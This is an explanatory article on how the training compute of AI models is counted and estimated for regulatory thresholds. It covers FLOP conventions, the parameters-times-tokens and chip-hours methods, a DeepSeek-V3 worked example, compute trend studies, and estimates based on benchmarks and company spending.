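# Measuring and estimating the training compute of AI models

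## What training compute is and why regulators want it measured

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. A modern model is a fixed pattern of calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, computers repeatedly run data through the model and adjust the parameters slightly each time, so that the output gets closer to what the developer wants. Training compute has grown enormously since the 1950s. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion piece in the journal *Communications of the ACM*, lists 7 × 10⁵ operations for the Perceptron, a simple learning machine from 1958, and up to 3 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4, though the GPT-4 figure is an estimate made outside OpenAI.

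Laws in the EU and California now use a model's total training compute to decide whether its developer has extra duties. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. However, developers seldom publish the figure, and they have no shared method for counting it.

### Amounts, speeds and formats

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, so counting FLOP is mostly a matter of adding up the operations in each matrix multiplication. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, a documentation page for an open-source training library from Google, states that multiplying an A-by-B matrix by a B-by-C matrix takes 2ABC FLOP. Multiplying a 2-by-3 matrix by a 3-by-4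 matrix therefore takes 48 FLOP, because the result has eight entries and each entry needs three multiplications and three additions (counting the addition of the first product to zero).

The 2 in that rule is a convention. Many chips have a circuit that multiplies and adds in one step. Lennart Heim, a researcher in compute governance, noted in the four-part 2021 series *Transformative AI and Compute* that some people count this step as one FLOP and others as two. Two careful people's counts for the same training run can therefore differ by a factor of two.

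FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast hardware works. Training compute is the total number of operations performed during training, measured in FLOP. A chip that performs 100 operations per second for 10 seconds has done 1,000 operations, and a chip half as fast does the same 1,000 in 20 seconds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the realistic example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs for a week at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s.

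People often confuse the two quantities, partly because "FLOPs" can abbreviate either. A commenter on *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted someone who had almost certainly compared a speed for the human brain with a total for the training of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. That person put the brain at about 10¹⁶ "flops" and GPT-3's training at about 10²³, inferred that GPT-3 had used ten million times more compute than the brain, and wondered why human-level AI had not arrived. On those numbers, GPT-3's training took as many operations as a brain performs in ten million seconds, or a bit under four months. Heim commented on the same post that readers often mistook published totals of training compute for a measure of performance.

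The A100 figure also assumes that the chip runs at top speed all week, which rarely happens. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. It falls below 100% because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, the work doesn't divide perfectly among them, and the software that translates a model's code into chip instructions is imperfect. At 40% utilization, for example, the same week yields about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Anyone estimating total compute from hardware therefore needs to know the utilization, which the chip's specification sheet doesn't list.

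A chip's specifications list a peak speed for each number format. The format sets how many bits the hardware uses for each number, such as 32 in FP32, 16 in BF16 and 8 in FP8. Shorter formats run faster because the chip has less data to process and move. This raises the question of whether an 8-bit multiplication should count as much compute as a 32-bit one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* treating all operations equally. Heim and Koessler don't distinguish between formats either, and would also include integer operations. This keeps the rule simple, but two runs with equal totals may have needed rather different amounts of hardware.

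A language model's training compute depends mainly on its number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it is trained on, so size alone is a poor guide. Heim's series compares GPT-3, which has about 175 billion parameters, with the Chinese model PanGu-α, which has about 207 billion but took less than a fifth of the compute to train. Some models also use only part of their parameters, the "active" ones, to process each token, which further weakens the link between size and compute.

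Developers also train models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training covers all later training that shapes the model's behavior, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning. People disagree about whether the compute total should include post-training, and the answer affects the argument about regulation.

### Why rules came to hang on this number

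Policymakers care about training compute because researchers have found "scaling laws" that relate it to a model's loss, a measure of the model's errors on the task it trains on. As compute increases, loss falls along a fairly smooth curve. Developers acted on this finding, and from 2010 the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year.

Compute is also physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with data and algorithms, which are hard to control once published because anyone can copy them, and with talent, which is hard to quantify. Chips come from very few suppliers, sit in large buildings that use a lot of power, and can be counted by an inspector.

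A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Applying one requires a count of the operations used to train the model. Counting an actor's chips is a different task, although hardware records can help to check a claim about a model. Sastry and colleagues claim that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify, but they are less confident about training compute, and acknowledge in a footnote that measures of it are "not yet fully standardized".

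Heim and Koessler, who make the detailed case for thresholds, argue that training compute tracks capability and so, roughly, risk. A developer can calculate it cheaply and can't easily avoid the threshold, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check usage without seeing the model's design or its data. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler assume a rather optimistic $1.80 per hour for an H100 chip, which puts the hardware cost of the final training run alone at about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for 10²⁶. A high threshold therefore spares small firms and academics, at least until chips get cheaper.

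Training compute is useful to regulators largely because developers can estimate it before training begins. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before it is released. A developer planning a run on tens of thousands of chips has to estimate the compute beforehand anyway, so a regulator can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft, while training is still under way.

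Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but all three correlations are loose. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and capabilities can jump (or seem to) while loss falls smoothly. Harm also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using a compute threshold only as a first filter. Crossing it should trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, perhaps with a few precautions in the meantime. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer has to keep. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although the number of users doesn't itself measure harm.

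The AI researcher Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given capability requires, and they expect regulators will have to adjust the thresholds. They mainly reply that if crossing a threshold only triggers a closer review, a false alarm leads only to some testing and paperwork. That seems right, but it helps less with misses, since a dangerous model that needed little compute would not trigger the review. For those cases, Heim and Koessler rely on other kinds of regulation.

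People accept too readily that compute is easy to measure. Heim and Koessler write that no standardized method exists. They recommend one, but add that the exact details are not critical because the compute of large training runs quadruples every year. This is fair for tracking a trend, since at that rate of growth a factor-of-two error shifts a model by six months. The details matter more for a legal threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and one convention gives a model 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP while another gives it 1.4 × 10²⁵, the choice of convention decides whether the legal duties apply.

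The counting rule could matter even more for post-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They point out that scaling laws describe pretraining and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to its compute (the highest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model at 200%). If fine-tuning counted, developers who adapt someone else's model would also have to measure every version again. Yet they cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The 1% figure also describes what developers did up to mid-2024. A developer who shifted a large share of training into reinforcement learning could lower the counted total without making the model weaker.

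### How researchers posed the measurement problem

Complaints about the lack of a standard method for measuring training compute predate the thresholds. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) looked for ways AI developers could back up claims about their own work. Some developers already reported compute figures in their papers, but the report argued that without a standard method, even a developer who wanted to make a checkable claim could not state it in a form comparable with anyone else's. Compute was hard to count because a single run might mix number formats or types of hardware, or start from a pretrained model that someone else had already used compute to train.

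Brundage and colleagues suggested that an auditor who knew how much computing power a company had could compare it with the amount the company reported for a project, and look into how the rest was being used. They recommended only that one or more labs account for a single project in great detail and report on whether others could adopt the method. They did not ask everyone for comprehensive reports, because such accounting is costly and might only work for simple projects. They also left open who should get to see the results.

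Reporting was no better in academic publishing. According to *Please Report Your Compute*, none of the papers that won awards or honorable mentions at three AI conferences in 2021 (ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS) stated their compute unambiguously, for example as a number of FLOP. NeurIPS encouraged reporting but typically required only a description of the hardware and training setup. Part of the reason was a lack of tools. Profilers, programs that count operations while other software runs, sometimes counted too many or too few. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, also observed that many tools only estimate compute and that others work with only one vendor's products. *Please Report Your Compute* recommends publishing the total FLOP of the final training run together with the number format. Including earlier experiments would be more rigorous but harder, according to the paper.

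Heim came to the problem from forecasting. The third part of *Transformative AI and Compute* reports that developers rarely published total compute or spending, so researchers who wanted to study trends had to build their own datasets first. Heim's appendix to the series lists open questions, with the warning that it is "not a research agenda or anything close to it". A few of them concern measurement. Heim asked which metrics are most informative about hardware performance, and marked that question as one of the more important. Peak FLOP/s seemed inadequate, so Heim asked whether benchmarks on real AI workloads could do better. Heim also asked how a metric should account for utilization, and which models belong in a dataset of compute trends, given that efficient systems were appearing more often. The list does not include how a developer should count operations to comply with a law.

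Heim calls measuring compute "a prerequisite to regulating or allocating compute" in the *Transformative AI and Compute Reading list* (compiled while at the Centre for the Governance of AI and last updated in November 2023, with minor changes in 2024). The readings under that heading are mostly about how much computing capacity a country has and how governments could monitor AI development, though they include the section by Brundage and colleagues on reporting. The research directions that Sastry and colleagues proposed in 2024 are closer to the auditor's problem. They include finding ways for an actor to prove a claim about its compute without exposing secrets, and piloting the detailed accounting that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020. Neither text contains a question about the counting rules themselves.

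Thresholds made those rules important. The Frontier Model Forum argued that thresholds can't achieve their aim without clear standards for measuring and reporting compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) examined how to design standards that are practical, hard to game and don't discourage developers from managing risks responsibly.

It helps to split the problem into three questions, because they need different kinds of evidence:

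- What counts? Someone has to decide whether post-training, earlier experiments and low-precision operations belong in the total.
- How can an outsider estimate the total, either from details that the developer has published or without them?
- What would make a developer's own figure comparable with other developers' figures, and how could anyone check it?

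## Counting operations from published details of the model and the hardware

An outsider can estimate training compute in two ways if the developer has published enough detail. One is to multiply the number of operations the model needs per token by the number of training tokens. The other is to calculate how many operations the chips could have performed while they ran, then discount for the time they spent idle. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used both methods in 2018 for OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually cited as *AI and Compute*. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a 2022 guide by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, explains them more fully. Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps a large public database of such estimates. The European Commission has since given developers the same two methods.

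### From parameters and tokens

A language model is mostly a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of parameters. A layer that turns N numbers into M numbers has about N × M parameters. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input number and adds the result to a running sum. Running the whole model once on one token (the forward pass) therefore takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition.

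Training also needs a backward pass. The computer compares the model's prediction with the real next token, then works back from the last layer to the first, doing two calculations at each one. The first finds how the error would change if each parameter in the layer changed, which tells the training algorithm what to adjust. The second finds how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, because the layer below needs that result for its own calculation. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass did, so the backward pass adds about 4 operations per parameter. The total is 6:

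training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the developer trains the model on the same text twice, the text's tokens count twice. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) popularized the formula.

The 6 is approximate. The first layer has nothing below it, so the computer can skip the second backward calculation there. Updating the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but only once per batch of data, and batches are large. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used batches of about 63 million tokens for most of DeepSeek-V3's training, so the updates added a negligible amount of arithmetic per token.

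Epoch AI recommends caution when using software to count operations, because none of the profilers it tried could reliably count those in a full training step. Tools that measure only the forward pass worked, so someone estimating compute can measure that pass and multiply the count by three.

In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parameters are active for each token. Many layers contain a set of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts require no computation for that token in the forward or backward pass, so the formula should use active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Using the larger number would overstate its training compute 18-fold and place it well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, when the correct count is about a third of the threshold.

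The shortcut also misses some operations and counts some that never happen:

- Attention is the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones. Its cost grows with the length of the text, and some of that cost has no parameters attached to it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* drops this term because it was small for the models studied there, which were wide relative to the length of text they read.
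- An embedding table converts each token into a list of numbers. The computer only looks up a row, so these parameters need almost no arithmetic in the forward pass. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with 768 numbers each takes 38 million parameters, which is trivial in a model with 100 billion parameters but a large share of one with 100 million.
- To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again during the backward pass. The chips really do perform these operations, but the formula excludes them.

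Researchers disagree on whether to count embeddings. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes how the 2020 study left them out of both the parameter count and the compute, while the 2022 Chinchilla study included them. Ignoring embeddings and attention length causes systematic error for small models that read long texts, according to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). Both effects are usually modest for the largest models.

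### From chips and time

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Developers often report the number of chips and the training time as a single figure, in chip-days or chip-hours. The estimator takes the peak speed from the manufacturer's datasheet, choosing the row for the number format used in training, and usually has to guess the utilization.

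Epoch's example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020 that generates images. OpenAI's blog post stated that one version, iGPT-L, trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an NVIDIA chip. It did not state the number format. Epoch assumed the 16-bit format FP16, because a large company training a large model in 2020 would probably have wanted the speed. The V100's datasheet lists a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s for FP16, but only on special circuits that need the model's dimensions to fit certain patterns. Epoch would normally have assumed 30% to 40% utilization and chose 30% for that reason. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

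2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 40%, the answer would have been 1.1 × 10²².

Evidence supports the 30% to 40% range, though it is scattered. The guide's own measurements ran from 30% to 75% on single chips running image models. The published figures it collected for large language models spread over many chips ran from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current documentation for the database, gives 30% to 50% as typical of large training runs. A guess within that range will rarely be wrong by more than a factor of two, as long as the run was large and competently engineered. Small academic runs could fall well below it.

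### Both methods on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 makes a good test because its developer published the inputs for both methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, so the first method gives:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The report also gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining on H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 hours, and post-training took 5,000. The example below leaves out these two stages, which together add less than 5%. DeepSeek's total excludes earlier research and trial runs.

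The second method needs a peak speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek staff, reported a speed of 432 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 43.7% of the BF16 peak, which puts the peak at about 988 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, 2.664 million chip-hours would yield 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The operation count is about 35% of this, well within the normal range.

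However, DeepSeek ran most of its matrix multiplications in FP8, which in theory doubles the speed. Utilization was only about 17% when measured against the FP8 peak. Neither peak is quite the right one, since attention and several other parts of the model stayed in higher-precision formats. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processing units to move data between chips.

Suppose an outsider had only the chip-hours. The estimate would then depend on two guesses:

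| Assumed utilization | With BF16 peak | With FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 40% | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |

With the BF16 peak, the estimate in every row is within about 45% of the operation count. An outsider who knew that DeepSeek had trained in FP8 could reasonably have used the FP8 peak instead, and would then have overestimated by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9. The highest estimate falls just short of the EU threshold. Most published utilization figures come from 16-bit training, so they don't transfer to FP8.

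The 35% utilization is also a weaker check than it looks, because it shows only that the two methods are consistent at a plausible utilization. If DeepSeek had reported half the true hours, the implied utilization would have been about 70% of the BF16 peak, which would look suspicious, but a plausible 35% of the FP8 peak. The inputs to both methods also come from DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's own count, reported by Zhao and colleagues, is about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the shortcut (6 × 37 billion). Attention explains most of the difference. Zhao and colleagues also report two utilization figures for the same run, 38.9% and 43.7%. The lower figure counts only about half of the possible token-to-token comparisons, because a token can draw only on earlier tokens and the other half are irrelevant. Dividing the two corresponding speeds by the number of tokens each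 chip processed per second gives 250 billion and 280 billion operations per token. The pretraining total is therefore 3.3, 3.7 or 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and utilization is 35%, 39% or 44%, depending on how one counts attention. This 25% range could determine whether a model near a legal threshold exceeds it.

A rougher outside estimate also came close to the 2.8 million total chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens for this model, and estimated 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. The match is partly luck, because developers often depart from the rule.

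### Conventions, and why Epoch prefers to count operations

Epoch AI counts a fused multiply-add (a multiplication and an addition in one step) as two operations, because chip makers do so when they state peak speeds. Some profilers count it as one. Someone who takes a model's operation count from such a profiler and a peak speed from a datasheet will get half the true utilization.

Epoch does not adjust its operation counts for number format. Amodei and Hernandez used the same rule in 2018, as quoted by AI Impacts, a research group that tracks AI progress. The format still affects estimates made with the hardware method. Epoch gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100 chip. The developers did not report the format or whether they used the chip's special circuits, and those two details alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

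The count also depends on which training is included. Epoch's total covers pretraining, including the pretraining of any existing model the developer started from, and the database records fine-tuning in a separate column. The 2022 guide recommends leaving out trial runs, mainly because papers rarely report them.

When both methods are possible, Epoch prefers to count operations. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens and can state them exactly, while utilization depends on many engineering details that few developers publish. This objection doesn't apply if the developer reports utilization. The guide still recommends using both methods as a sanity check. For the few models where this was possible, the two estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. That is encouraging, but models with enough published detail for both methods are probably easier to estimate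 than most.

Chip-hours with a guessed utilization should sometimes be preferred to the formula. They would be much safer for a mixture-of-experts model whose developer publishes only the total number of parameters, because the formula could then be wrong by a factor of ten or more. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 18 times as many parameters in total as it uses for each token.

### Trends built on these estimates

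Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, applied the two methods to 123 "milestone" models published between 1952 and 2022. To qualify, a model had to advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, for example through more than 1,000 citations. For models from 2020 onward, which had had little time to collect citations, the researchers used their own judgment. They counted only the final training run and found three trends:

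| Period and models | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all models | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Late 2015–2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The first era roughly follows Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The second begins with deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The third covers a separate group of very expensive projects at large companies, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo.

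Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about two. To allow for this, they repeated the analysis many times, each time multiplying each estimate by a random number between one half and two. Such errors matter little when tracking training compute, which grew ten-billion-fold after 2010 according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the study.

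An error that changes over time would be worse than a constant one. According to the summary, the researchers often assumed 10% utilization, well below the 30% to 40% in their own guide. If real utilization rose from 10% to 40% over a decade, estimates that assumed it was constant would miss two of about twenty doublings. This would only lengthen the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 6.

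The choice of models has a larger effect. Amodei and Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, using about 15 models, while Sevilla and colleagues found 5.7 months. Over five years, the first rate means growth by a factor of about 200,000 and the second about 1,500. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to the 31 models from September 2012 to December 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. The earlier analysis had therefore not miscounted anything, and its result differed because the period it covered happened to end just after the first very large projects appeared.

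Training compute may have followed a single trend that slowed after 2017, or the large projects may have formed a separate trend, in which case Amodei and Hernandez fitted one line through both groups. Sevilla and colleagues favor the second reading, partly because GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the most compute-intensive model of 2017. But they first picked the large-scale models by eye and then chose a statistical cutoff to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. Looser cutoffs moved the doubling time for large-scale models only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. With so few models, it is hard to tell a real slowdown from noise.

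The sample also underrepresents commercial systems with few public details. Sevilla and colleagues suspected that adding more obscure models would shorten the average doubling time in the recent eras.

Later work with more data suggests that the growth rate is fairly robust. In a 2024 update, Epoch AI selected models in four ways (all notable models, frontier models, top language models, and the top models of leading companies) and found that training compute had recently grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year in each group. It also found similar rates whether it followed the top 5, 10 or 15 models. By September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* showed growth by a factor of 4.4 a year for notable models since 2010.

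Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (with a 90% range of 4 to 6), which means it doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch's database now covers over 3,700 models, according to its *AI scaling*. Many of their developers published too little for either method, so Epoch labels its estimates by confidence and sometimes has to infer compute from benchmark scores.

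## Estimating the compute of models whose details are secret

Developers of leading commercial models usually don't disclose how many parameters, training tokens or chip-hours they used. Outsiders have to estimate training compute from evidence such as the model's test scores, the hardware its developer probably had, and the developer's spending and prices. All of these estimates require a guess about how efficiently the developer works, which is also secret.

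### Reading compute off benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score models. When one developer trains a family of models in the same way at different sizes, scores rise fairly predictably with compute. The link is looser between developers, who use different data and methods, but models with more compute still tend to score higher. Epoch AI uses this correlation when it has little else to go on:

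1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute is known, such as Meta's Llama 3.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. Find the unknown model's score on the curve and read off the compute at that point.
4. Hold back some of the scores and check that the fitted values are still reasonable without them.
5. Combine the result with anything known about the developer's computing resources.

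The curve is S-shaped because scores can't exceed 100% or fall much below the level of random guessing. It is therefore nearly flat at both ends, where small differences in score imply large differences in compute. On an illustrative curve where ten times more compute raises a model's score from 50% to 88%, a model that scores 53% instead of 50% would appear to have used 15% more compute, but one that scores 98% instead of 95% would appear to have used three times as much.

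Using many benchmarks helps, as long as some are still hard enough to distinguish the models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observed that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Their statistical framework puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. This gives a better score to start from, but researchers still have to convert it into an estimate of compute.

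A more serious problem is that the conversion assumes the unknown developer is as efficient as the developers whose models were used to fit the curve. If those developers needed 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a given score, but the unknown developer has better methods and needed only a third of that, the conversion gives 10²⁶ FLOP when the true figure is 3.3 × 10²⁵. If the unknown developer is more efficient by some factor, the estimate is too high by the same factor, and it is too low if the developer is less efficient.

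Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a curve would overestimate the compute of the model in question by a factor of 2.4 if it were fitted to models six months older, and by a factor of six if it were fitted to models a year older.

Epoch AI therefore suggests fitting the curve only to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it used models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This should reduce the error, but it requires judging the secretive developer's efficiency, which is hard without knowing how much compute it used. Testing the curve on held-out scores can't reveal this error, because those scores come only from models with known compute. If developers who publish their compute are on average less efficient than those who don't, which seems plausible, the method will systematically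 overestimate compute.

Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to infer compute from capability scores. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports data from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, showing that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. An outsider with only the scores would probably infer that pretraining compute had grown. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so part of the apparent growth may be real, but there is no reason to expect its effect on scores to follow a curve based mostly on pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 against 149, though the test setups differed.

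Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, since the estimates come from those scores. Its database records the estimation method so that researchers can filter out such estimates.

### How uncertain the published estimates are

Epoch AI gives each model in its database one of three confidence labels, each of which stands for a 90% range around the compute estimate. The range extends by a factor of 3 either way for "confident", 10 for "likely", and 31 for "speculative". The table shows these ranges for a model estimated at 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column is based on the simplifying assumption that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

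| Label | 90% range | Chance that the true figure is below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ | Under 0.1% |
| Likely | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Speculative | 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁷ | About 14% |

So even a speculative estimate is decent evidence that this model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But the estimate equals California's threshold of 10²⁶, so it can't show whether the model exceeds that one, whatever its label. To be 95% sure that a model exceeds 10²⁶, an outsider would need an estimate of at least 3 × 10²⁶ if it is labeled "confident", 10²⁷ if "likely", or 3.1 × 10²⁷ if "speculative".

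Epoch AI may label an estimate "confident" even if it had to guess the utilization. Its "speculative" estimates usually rest on credible ranges for unreported details, such as the training time and the hardware. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-4, whose estimate is based on secondhand reports that allow a rough guess at how long OpenAI trained the model and on what chips.

The uncertainties in such guesses multiply. Suppose a developer has 50,000 H100s and trained a model for two to six months at 30% to 50% utilization in BF16. The total is then between 7.7 × 10²⁵ and 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fivefold range. If the developer might also have used only half of the chips, or might have trained in FP8 at twice the speed, the range becomes twentyfold. It would be wider still if the outsider were unsure how many chips the developer has.

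The labels are coarse, so the uncertainty for a particular model may be smaller than its label suggests. Each label covers a model's parameter count, dataset size and compute, and reflects whichever is most uncertain. A model with a fairly good compute estimate can therefore be labeled "speculative" because its parameter count is a wild guess.

### Why spending is a weak guide

Companies have to account for what they spend on compute, but that spending also covers experiments, abandoned runs, unreleased models and serving users, so the total alone doesn't show how much compute went into training a particular model.

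A conversion between dollars and FLOP can be off by nearly a factor of two, even when the hourly price is agreed. At 40% utilization in BF16, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which costs about $126 million at the $1.80 per hour that Heim and Koessler assumed. They put the cost of such a run at about $70 million, which implies that each chip did 1.8 times as much useful work per hour (72% of the BF16 peak, or 36% of the FP8 peak).

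Josh You of Epoch AI (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reported that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for almost 80 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at $126 million each, or almost 40 if chips cost twice as much. Anthropic did not release dozens of such models that quarter. It also had a large business to run, with $17 billion in revenue for the quarter according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

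Counting only a company's spending on training narrows the estimate of a model's compute, but not by much. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. That $4.1 billion would pay for more than 30 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and it includes research experiments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute spending is expected to reach $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. That total covers both research and serving users, so either could account for the increase.

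The price of compute also varies. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute from its multi-year deals. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news item on the same filing, short-term commitments made up $5 billion of the $9.9 billion spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter. About half of the money therefore bought noticeably less compute per dollar than the other half. TMTPost also reports that this spending rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, or from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. Anyone using spending to measure training compute would have inferred that it grew by more than 75% in three months, when part of the increase came from higher prices.

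Spending does set a ceiling, since a developer can't spend more on one run than it spends in total. That ceiling used to be more informative. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to You, enough for about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same optimistic price, which is low enough to rule out some guesses. The equivalent ceiling for the third quarter of 2026 alone is nearly 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, higher than almost any figure that anyone would seriously propose.

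Outsiders would learn more if developers published how they divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to track. But to help estimate a particular model's training compute, the published allocation would have to separate that model's final training run from other research.

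The cost of a single run is much better evidence than a company's budget. After Anthropic contacted the AI writer Ethan Mollick about an article, he published a correction, which Simon Willison (2025) quoted that March. It said that, according to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, the run used 1.6 to 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP at $1.80 per H100-hour and 40% utilization. At $4 per hour, the low end drops to 0.7 × 10²⁵. Anthropic's remark therefore puts the model below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but leaves some doubt about whether it exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

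### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates, but on December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave them some information to check against. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, also of Anthropic, made the same points on Twitter. Kaplan argued that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years.

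This fits the expected error in benchmark-based estimates. If Anthropic's methods improved faster than those of the developers in the fit, its models would appear to have used more compute than they did. But this isn't proof, because Anthropic did not say which estimates were too high or how they were made. The bias could also have come from assuming that Anthropic used more of its chips for each run, or a faster number format, than it did.

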